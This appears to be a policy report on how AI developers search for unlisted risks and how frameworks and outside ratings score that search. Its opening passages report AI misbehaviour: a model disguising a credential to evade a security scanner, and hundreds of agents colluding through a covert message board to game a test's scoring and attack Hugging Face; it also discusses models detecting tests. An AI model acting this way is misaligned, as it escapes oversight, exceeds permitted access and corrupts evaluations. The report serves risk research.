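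In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it, then reassembled it. Earlier models had usually stopped at such restrictions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions. It then restored limited access. Loss of control was already a known risk, but the company's tests had not covered what a very persistent model would do.

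Researchers have also turned harmful conversations with chatbots into tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots on 16 behaviours that an earlier study observed in "delusion spirals", conversations in which a user's false beliefs grow. The behaviours include endorsing a delusion, telling users that their ideas have grand significance and expressing romantic feelings for them. This kind of harm is closer to a new domain, because it doesn't require an attacker or a model that escapes control. Petri's first release also scored models for encouraging delusions.

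In each of these cases, the behaviour was added to a list of things to measure. This is an improvement, but it commits a company to less than adding a domain to its safety framework would.

### The July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to use a shared store of software packages as a message board. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

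Cyber offence and loss of control were already among the Code's specified risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, also tells developers to consider collusion between AI systems and lack of oversight.

The route was much less familiar. Hundreds of agents divided the work of defeating a test, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One of the investigators expressed surprise on the blog Planned Obsolescence and called the attack "a major warning shot". METR's findings fit the description of a new route within known domains, though METR did not set out to decide whether the risk was new. A developer could have listed "collusion" as a risk and still had no test that would reveal this version of it.

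Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the message board, and neither would the test's score, which was meant to record whether an agent had broken into its target. People had to read what the agents wrote to each other to find it. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. METR did not investigate that period, but someone reading those earlier transcripts might have noticed the message boards two months before the attack.

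This kind of reading takes a lot of work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### What testers and transcripts can miss

Testers need some idea of what harm looks like to recognise it. In the 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers whether attacks had made the chatbot say something bad. The reviewers' agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. Specialists can supply that knowledge in known fields, but nobody may know which specialist to ask about an unfamiliar harm. It therefore helps to record replies that seemed strange,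 even if no one could explain why.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at rates much closer to those for real conversations.

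Making invented scenarios more realistic helps too, but it can weaken the search. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter for implausible details, and the typical rate at which Claude models openly stated suspicion fell by 47%. However, the changes also hid opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. If a model doesn't notice an opportunity, the test doesn't show what it would do with one. Anthropic later added an option to run Petri with a product's real instructions and surrounding software.

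Slow social harms are harder to find because much of the evidence lies outside any conversation. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio cannot show how conversations affect people's lives, and recommend combining it with user surveys and other research. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may produce hundreds of pleasant, harmless transcripts while he loses touch with his friends. Some conversations are also missing from the data. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' apps, so their main analysis would not cover a companion app built on OpenAI's models. A strict reading of Measure 3.5 would allow a developer to watch only for risks it had already identified, and such a developer might never seek the missing evidence.

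In the medicine shortage, each purchasing agent's transcript would show a sensible order from an approved supplier. The first person to notice a problem would probably be a pharmacist with an empty shelf, who might not know that AI agents had placed the orders.

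## Why searches drift toward familiar and measurable hazards

A search has drifted if its instructions allow any serious hazard but it mostly finds hazards that someone had already named and could already test for. Familiar hazards are usually the measurable ones too, but not always. Nuclear weapons are a familiar danger that AI companies struggle to test for. OpenAI counts chatbot replies that encourage emotional reliance, but company safety frameworks leave that risk out.

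OpenAI's lists are consistent with a drift toward familiar hazards. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, included a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns" alongside four named categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), names eight categories. Six are the old categories or pieces of them, such as AI self-improvement, which OpenAI split off from model autonomy. Researchers had already written about the other two: sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and the undermining of safeguards.

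Meta's list has grown in a similar way. Its first framework covered two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which provides for workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. The revised version adds loss of control as a third domain and describes nuclear and radiological weapons and AI control of physical machinery as emerging concerns. All of these already appear somewhere in the EU Code's lists.

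Even an excellent search would produce the same lists if the familiar dangers were the only severe ones, so the lists don't prove that either company searched badly. Each proposed cause of drift therefore needs its own evidence.

### Memory and the supply of tests

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described an experiment closer to a risk search. They showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, participants should have put far more weight on "all other problems", but they added much too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. The result supports Koessler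 and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can seem more complete than it is.

When Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, announced *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, it described itself as "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). The framework rates discriminatory outcomes from AI summaries of job applicants' CVs as highly likely because there is "a large body of research" on them. The rating may well be right, but the amount of research on a harm measures how much attention researchers have paid to it, so a harm that nobody had studied could never be rated highly likely on that basis. Cohere gives better reasons for some other ratings, such as the controls that businesses place on their staff's use of AI.

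Teams also tend to look where they have tools. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already knew and understood the risks they test:

- 170 test predefined risks with predetermined prompts or triggers.
- 33 look for new forms of a risk that people already understand.
- 5 test well-documented machine learning problems that safety researchers seldom consider.
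- 2 look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Work of this last kind has found such behaviour, with AI agents copying one another like a herd. But benchmarks are normally fixed tests, so most are unlikely to reveal new risks. The count is better evidence of what tools searchers have than of how well they have searched.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks with the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks and had a language model decide which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code each question tested. To check the model, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

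On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% for unreliable performance, with some questions counting towards both. Across the collection, only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks and 17 CBRN risks. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion and coordination failures between AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues single out collusion and coordination failures as risk sources in the Code that closely match the problems of governing AI agents.

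Some of the larger totals are misleading. The Code's list includes the ability to process several kinds of media. 9,502 questions seemed to test this ability, but most only mentioned a picture or diagram in words. Most of the 813 questions counted under misalignment were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning and left out specialist ones such as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The zeros therefore show gaps in popular public benchmarks, and developers' private tests may cover some of those gaps.

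By September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* had scored 18 models on all four of the Code's specified risks, including loss of control. This is progress, but it is also what we would expect if searches drift toward familiar hazards, because the Code had named loss of control more than a year earlier. According to the paper, some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

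Even among the four specified risks, tests vary in maturity. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) based on the third draft of the Code, found that tests for cyber offence were quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Unlike Prandi and colleagues, Vanschoren did not classify individual questions, so the review gives a general impression and no coverage figures.

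Vanschoren also stresses that good tests need specialists, such as biologists for CBRN. Relying on specialists could make the imbalance last, because a company that has hired biologists and security experts to run its tests will probably ask the same people what else could go wrong. This effect is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

### Criteria that keep a risk out

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track, and Meta uses four similar ones to decide which belong in its framework. The last column of the table applies these criteria to emotional reliance on chatbots.

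| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | A causal path, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | The path is clear, but months of use are hard to simulate |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion | OpenAI counts the replies, but not the harm that follows |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Possible only if very many people are affected |
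| Net new | Impossible on that scale, or at that cost, without frontier AI | Almost the same wording | Doubtful, since people grew attached to weaker chatbots |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt at once, or no feasible remedy | Almost the same wording | Probably fails, because the harm is slow and often treatable |

The measurability criterion can become circular. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". If a risk has no test, OpenAI does not track it. No release then depends on testing for it, so the teams preparing releases have no need to build the test, and the risk remains untracked.

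Nuclear risk shows how searches can drift away from hazards that are hard to measure. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, partly because weapons builders need fissile material and specialised equipment, and partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is smaller, but the secrecy only makes it harder to measure.

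OpenAI removed persuasion from the list for reasons other than a shortage of tests. It judged that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

Meta requires a scenario that it can simulate, which has a similar effect to requiring that a risk be "measurable", though Meta has no criterion by that name. The company accepts that several outcomes may be catastrophic but sets them aside because methods for evaluating them are "too nascent". One is a gradual loss of human oversight, in which people rely on AI to supervise other AI until they lose the skill to step in.

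OpenAI and Meta both make some provision for risks they do not yet have tests for. OpenAI puts some of the risks it does not track into "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and invest in tests. Meta promises to design new assessments if its workshops identify a new outcome. Its highest risk level can also cover novel catastrophic risks that the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound". These provisions could work if someone has the money and time to build the missing tests, but neither company sets a deadline for them.

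Better tests would not be enough to get emotional reliance onto either list, because a listed risk must also involve harm that is instantaneous or irremediable. This requirement favours sudden disasters over slow ones. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually and leaves them to its other safety processes.

### Rules, imitation and legal risk

The Code may reinforce the preference for measurable risks, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. It requires measurable tiers for its four specified risks, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises it for giving too little guidance on how to turn such requirements into a working system. This gives companies a reason to prefer risks that already have tests. However, the Code allows other criteria for unlisted risks when tiers are unsuitable, and OpenAI adopted its measurability criterion three months before the final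 Code appeared.

OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to describe how it meets the Code, and keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it. In principle, a risk could therefore enter OpenAI's assessment under the Code without meeting the Preparedness Framework's five criteria.

There is direct evidence that developers imitate one another. OpenAI says in footnotes that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Frontier safety policies spread quickly after METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had one by the time of METR's survey. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google and OpenAI, describes an emerging consensus on domains such as CBRN and advanced cyber threats.

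Agreement between companies is weak evidence when they copy each other or start from the same list, so the fact that OpenAI and Meta both set aside slow harms should count for little more than one company's judgement. Copying a good practice is still sensible, and companies could also agree because they have read the same evidence.

Writing a risk down can also create legal trouble, because a company that records a danger and then releases the model gives a future plaintiff evidence that it foresaw the harm. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53 a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework short and vague.

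Staying silent about a risk gives a company only limited protection, though. Under European product liability law, the development-risk defence does not depend on what the producer actually knew, and records of a careful search could help a company show that it took reasonable care. There is no direct evidence that fear of liability has kept a risk off a list, but a company with this motive would have no reason to disclose it.

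### When checkable procedure replaces the purpose

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the quality of its work, because those systems leave records that an outsider can inspect. The organisation may then produce the records without changing its work, which Power called decoupling, or reshape its work to suit the audit, which he called colonisation.

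A search for unlisted risks could become decoupled or colonised. In a decoupled search, staff hold a workshop and file the minutes, but the release decision still depends on the usual tests. In a colonised search, staff start to favour hazards that are easy to document because they have a name, a score and a threshold. Colonisation may be the worse problem because it changes what staff look for, while they can still seem busy and sincere.

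In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power added that professionals increasingly put managing the risk to their own reputations ahead of managing the risks they are supposed to control. This fits the worry about liability. A safety team that misses a well-known danger will look incompetent, but few people will blame it for missing one that nobody else had thought of.

Outsiders can add to the problem if they read too much into a score. When 21 people tried the dashboard for the Code's four specified risks, 20 reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it does not represent. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but it suggests how a good score on four risks could be mistaken for evidence of overall safety.

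Power's theory does not predict how far any particular search will drift. The records and procedures he criticizes also let outsiders check a developer's claims, which the public would otherwise have to take on trust.

### The case for concentrating on a few risks

Specialists' time is scarce, and a company that spreads it across fifty vague possibilities may protect nobody. When a risk is well modelled, such as a biological weapon attack, specialists can work out the steps an attacker would have to take, test which ones the AI model makes easier, and block that help. Any threshold for a risk that nobody can measure would be close to arbitrary, and outsiders could not hold the company to it.

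The Frontier Model Forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also concentrate their efforts by separating manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Vanschoren recommends reserving expensive safety tests mainly for models that pass an initial capability threshold or that companies will use in high-risk fields. OpenAI defends its high severity threshold as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

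A developer can leave a risk out of its framework and still examine it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers content safety and the model's general behaviour as well as the three catastrophic domains. OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on emotional well-being.

The familiar dangers may also be familiar because they are the worst. Many capable people have spent years thinking about how AI could cause a catastrophe, so they probably haven't missed most of the ways. This is a good reason to expect few completely new domains of harm. It is a weaker reason to expect few new routes to harm, because a model can gain an ability, or companies can connect thousands of agents, before anyone has had long to think about the consequences.

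Together, these arguments justify spending most of the safety budget on a few severe risks, but not ignoring a risk just because no test for it exists.

### Telling drift from justified focus

A search that has drifted toward familiar and measurable hazards can produce the same list as a sensibly focused one, so the difference must lie in how the company made the list. The focus is justified if the company considered other hazards and set them aside for reasons to do with the danger itself, such as low severity, physical barriers or adequate protection elsewhere. The search has drifted if nobody raised those other hazards, or if the company dropped them only because it had no test, expert or example to follow.

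To check whether a risk is untracked only because no good test for it exists, a company can imagine that one became available tomorrow. If the company would then start tracking the risk, it should be paying someone to build the test.

By this standard, OpenAI's decision on persuasion counts as focus, even if one thinks it underestimated the harm. Its decision on nuclear risk is mixed, because it gave one reason about the danger and another about measurement. Meta's treatment of gradual loss of oversight is closer to drift, because Meta accepts that the outcome could be catastrophic and gives the state of evaluation as its reason. But Meta has published the scenario and says it is working on it, so the judgment should depend on whether Meta produces a test.

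Spending is another way to check whether a company favors risks that are easy to measure. If it judges two risks about equally severe but spends fifty times as much on the one with a benchmark, it is probably doing so because that risk is easier to test. The exception is a company that has tried working on the other risk and learned that more money would achieve little. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because developers do not usually publish such budgets.

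### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to use different criteria for setting a threshold than for recording a risk and assigning someone to investigate it. Measurability is a reasonable condition for the first decision but a poor one for the second. A company could enter a risk in its register as "possibly severe, no test yet", with an owner and a date by which that person must propose a test or explain why none is feasible.

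A reserved budget would protect the search near release deadlines, when finishing known tests will always seem more urgent. But staff could still spend the money on familiar hazards, which produce results more reliably. The company could prevent this by restricting the budget to risks with no established test. It should not reward staff for the number of hazards they find, since that would encourage long lists of trivial ones.

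A separate team would not have to build the safeguards for whatever it found, so it would have less reason to prefer easy problems. It might still prefer them, as OpenAI's workstream for "unknown unknowns" suggests. A separate team may also know too little about the model. It would need early access to unreleased versions, regular contact with the people training them, and the right to raise possible risks with whoever decides on the release.

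Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state which risks a test leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks did clearly. This takes almost no effort and should reduce false reassurance, but it does not find new risks. They also recommend software that generates increasingly varied prompts, tests with several interacting agents, and a way for outsiders to submit discoveries and receive credit. Varied prompts will mostly reveal new ways to trigger known harms. Interacting agents and outside contributors seem more likely to reveal unfamiliar risks, such as purchasing agents exhausting the supply of a medicine.

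Developers could also plan for exploration in their frameworks. METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* includes exploratory research and red teaming to discover unforeseen risks, as well as the usual thresholds for named risks.

Any of these remedies could become the kind of ritual that Power described. A company can fund a search team, file the team's reports and still release every model on schedule. The team needs enough authority to delay a release when it finds a serious candidate risk that has no test, or at least to secure the money to build a test.

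## What developers commit to and how outside raters score it

A team that searches for unlisted risks has more authority if its company has publicly promised to search for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, compares the promises nine companies had made by 3 June 2026. Five had a public framework.

| Company | Framework | Commitment to look for new kinds of risk |
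|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Keep assessing whether serious risks may arise in other domains, and update its approach "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Use adversarial testing, red teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats in its systems |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026, and Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Review literature, consult experts, do internal research, monitor released models and investigate incidents |
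| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Model threats in advance to judge whether new capabilities bring new risks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No process specifically for unknown risks |

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework. Mistral may have a private one, because it has signed the EU Code, under which developers of the most advanced models give a framework to the AI Office.

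### What the promises amount to

Google DeepMind's promise doesn't specify a date, a team or a minimum effort. Outsiders can't confirm that the company has kept it until a new domain appears in the framework, as manipulation did in 2025. The company does describe a broad starting point, which includes its internal taxonomies, its own experts, outside research, and what its models can do and tend to do. But it has become vaguer about monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.0 of the framework listed sources of evidence such as attempted misuse, continued testing and updated threat models, while version 3.0 used only the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

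OpenAI's commitment mostly concerns security, since it covers vulnerabilities in the company's corporate, research and product systems. A tester who breaks into an internal server has found a security flaw OpenAI needs to know about, but red teaming the products is more likely to reveal a new way for a model to harm the public.

In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI provided for a "dedicated workstream" to identify and add "new or nascent categories of risk", and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Version 2 has no such workstream. Stelling and colleagues say that OpenAI would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept this part. The newer "Research Categories" don't replace the workstream, because they contain risks that OpenAI has already named.

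A company can have good reasons for removing a commitment, and may strengthen its internal practice while doing so. Outsiders can judge the change only if the company explains it. In February 2026, Anthropic published extensive reasoning for dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. It would help to know whether OpenAI found its lost workstream unproductive or moved the work elsewhere.

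Anthropic describes a fairly full set of ways to identify risks, but the Future of Life Institute concludes that neither of Anthropic's documents specifies a step before release for finding new risk domains. That is a strict reading, since staff could review literature and consult experts at any time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. Each report must discuss the specific ways its models might pose threats. Staff can regularly add new threats through these reports, but the reporting requirement does not instruct them to look for any.

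Meta's process is the most detailed, even without its expert workshops. For each new model, staff write down the capabilities they expect, their release plans and its intended uses, then compare the model with similar ones. One condition for threat modelling is somewhat circular, because it applies when Meta already thinks a model is likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario. A model whose danger lay outside every existing scenario would not meet that condition. Meta's separate commitment to examine models with new capabilities is better suited to an open-ended search for risks.

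### What companies write for regulators

Anthropic keeps two documents partly because its own thresholds differ from those in law. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework around statutory definitions and reserves the Responsible Scaling Policy for extreme risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

The compliance document covers all four of the Code's specified risks, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds for cyber offence or manipulation. In the compliance document, Anthropic defines systemic risks as foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm, "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The figures resemble those in California's law, but "including but not limited to" leaves room for harms that the law excludes. If AI purchasing agents caused a medicine shortage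 that killed a few hundred people, the harm would probably be too small for the Responsible Scaling Policy but could fit the compliance document's definition.

That document applies mainly to models Anthropic releases and covers only some of the company's internal uses. A risk search that follows it could therefore miss dangers that arise when the company uses a new model internally.

The institute's comparison uses the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, so it would omit a promise to search that appeared only in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for the Code. As companies write more documents for particular laws, raters who read only the best-known framework will become less reliable.

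### How SaferAI scores a promise to search

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scores such promises. Working there, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies that had kept a pledge from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They scored each company on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

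| Score | What the rater found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of a plan, but little information |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail and attention to unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scoring scale has smaller steps at both ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. They also mark down vague wording, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

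Two criteria cover the search for unknown risks before release. Criterion 1.2.1 applies to the company's own staff and criterion 1.2.2 to outsiders. For each group, the raters look for:

- a commitment to a process dedicated to identifying unknown risks that the model could create
- details of the resources, time and model access the testers get, and reasons for thinking these are adequate
- a description of the expertise needed to recognise hazards, and an explanation of why the testers have it

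The process can cover new domains or new routes to harm within known ones, such as the long-context route to a biological weapon. A company could therefore earn full marks without searching outside the known domains. Measure 3.2 of the EU Code has a similar weakness.

Suppose a company promises that eight staff members, including a psychiatrist and a supply-chain specialist, will spend four weeks with an unrestricted version of each major model. It explains why it chose these people and this length of time. It also promises a week of outside testing but gives few details. A rater might award 75% for the internal search and 25% for the external one. SaferAI weights them at 70% and 30%, so the combined score would be:

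0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 60%

### What the search is worth in the total

Risk identification makes up 25% of the overall score, and the search for unknown risks makes up 20% of that dimension. The company in the example would therefore gain 60% × 20% × 25%, or 3 percentage points overall. Companies can earn credit in two other parts of the rating for finding new risks or using what they find.

| What SaferAI rewards | Share of the overall score | Maximum gain |
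|---|---|---|
| Identifying unknown risks before release (1.2) | 25% × 20% | 5 points |
| Monitoring for new risks after release (3.2.4) | 25% × 50% × 10% | 1.25 points |
| Using red-team findings to update risk models (1.3.2.2) | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6 points |

The five points are slightly more than a company can gain for its measures against theft of the model, which earn at most about 4.4 points. Covering the known risks in the literature and justifying any exclusions is worth 10 points.

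The bigger problem is that SaferAI adds the scores together. A company that scored zero in all three rows of the table could still reach about 93% overall, even though its tests and safeguards would cover only the risks it already knew about. SaferAI could instead cap the total for any company without a credible search. A cap would fit the logic of risk management better, but the result would then depend heavily on one of the hardest criteria to judge.

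### Nine zeros and one 75%

The table gives each company's scores for finding unknown risks before release and monitoring for new risks afterwards, and its overall score. The scores come from version 3 of the paper by Stelling and colleagues. G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Magic is an American start-up.

| Company | Unknown risks before release | New risks after release | Overall |
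|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding unknown risks before release, although the paper's discussion section gives the number as eight. The other three hardly promised a search. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". Amazon's score of 10% on this criterion added half a point to its total.

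SaferAI calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best text any competitor has written for each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall and 75% for governance, but only 10% for finding unknown risks. A company that wanted a better search commitment would therefore have to look beyond its competitors' current frameworks, perhaps to OpenAI's 2023 beta or METR's sample framework.

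Meta scored 75% for finding new risks after release, which seems odd given its zero for finding them before. The score reflects its threat modelling and expert workshops, its willingness to add entirely new domains, and its promise to design tests for whatever the workshops found. Stelling and colleagues criticise Meta for not saying how often the exercises would happen, and for adding a new risk only if a model could carry out an entire threat scenario. In one passage they give Meta 50% on half of this criterion, instead of the 75% in their full table, which would lower its combined score to 62.5%, still the highest of the twelve.

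The contrast depends partly on which criterion SaferAI counted the workshops under. If the raters had also given Meta 50% for an internal search before release, its overall score would have risen by 1.75 points, to about 23%. They had a reason not to, since holding a workshop about possible catastrophes is different from having a team probe a particular model. But Meta now says it does its threat modelling in advance, so giving it no credit under the pre-release search criterion would be harder to defend today.

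Other companies' frameworks also include parts of a search for unlisted risks, but SaferAI credits them in its scores for tracking risks or for risk culture. NVIDIA keeps a repository of potential hazards and interviews its engineers about early warning signs. xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI.

Several of the scores are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and version 3 appeared after their assessment closed. Google and Meta have also revised their frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the table is best read as a record of the earlier documents. Anthropic's newer commitments might earn a little more than zero, because Stelling and colleagues count a literature review as a possible way to look for new risks.

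### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute has changed how it uses SaferAI's work. In its July 2025 index, it used SaferAI's scores for five companies. OpenAI scored 3% for identifying unknown risks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero.

For the 2026 edition, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but left the grading to a panel of seven experts. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each panel member grades the domains they know about from A to F and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the panel's grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

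| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The search for unknown risks has very little influence on these grades. It is one of three topics under risk identification, which is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. If a panel member weighted the topics, the indicators and the six domains equally, the search would count for about 1.4% of the overall grade. Nobody outside the panel knows the actual weight, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, along with a quotation where it found one.

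Another domain of the index, risk assessment, covers what companies have done rather than promised. Its indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report safety problems. Some of these activities could reveal an unlisted risk, but no indicator specifically covers whether anyone looked for one. A company that ran an excellent open-ended search but didn't mention it in its framework would have no obvious way to get credit for it.

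The index and SaferAI's ratings both find that companies search badly, but these findings are not independent, because the index's panel worked from SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Their rankings do differ, which suggests that the panel used its own judgement. Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the index and slightly below it in SaferAI's ratings. Google's lead was much larger in AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, where it scored 20% and Meta scored 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments, on which Meta was stronger, while the others also counted things like safety research.

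### Other rubrics

Before either of these ratings, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies from a British government document on frontier AI safety. No company met more than 82% of them. The highest score in SaferAI's paper is 34%, but the gap probably reflects different criteria more than any decline in safety. The British document described emerging practices, whereas SaferAI took its criteria from Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and recalculate the totals.

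The first rating system from SaferAI graded companies out of 5. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that all of them were far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above 4. The grades drew on all public documents, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round of ratings, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and assessing only the frameworks.

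*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven broad criteria with six grades, but does not apply them to any company. Its stated limitations are that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, that relatively few people may be qualified to use the rubric, and that it treats every criterion as equally important. An expert could use a broad criterion such as "robustness" to mark down a framework that includes no search for unlisted risks, but the rubric doesn't require the expert to check for one.

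METR describes what the frameworks have in common rather than scoring them. One common element is an intention to update the policy periodically. A company can use such an update to add a new risk domain, but only if someone has already found the risk.

### Do the ratings reward writing over searching?

SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI zero for finding unknown risks. Both companies have looked for such risks, Anthropic with Petri and Clio and OpenAI by auditing simulated conversations, but SaferAI gives credit for this work only if the company commits to it in its framework.

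Stelling and colleagues defend reading only frameworks with an example from Anthropic. The company described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but an outsider cannot tell from that paper whether the company still does it. A framework is a formal commitment to continue. Reading only frameworks also prevents large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more. They answer the worry that detailed promises could expose a company to lawsuits by saying that frameworks are supposed to create that kind of accountability.

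These are good reasons to score promises, but a score of zero is evidence that the company did not commit to a search, and only weak evidence that nobody there is searching. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong private practices.

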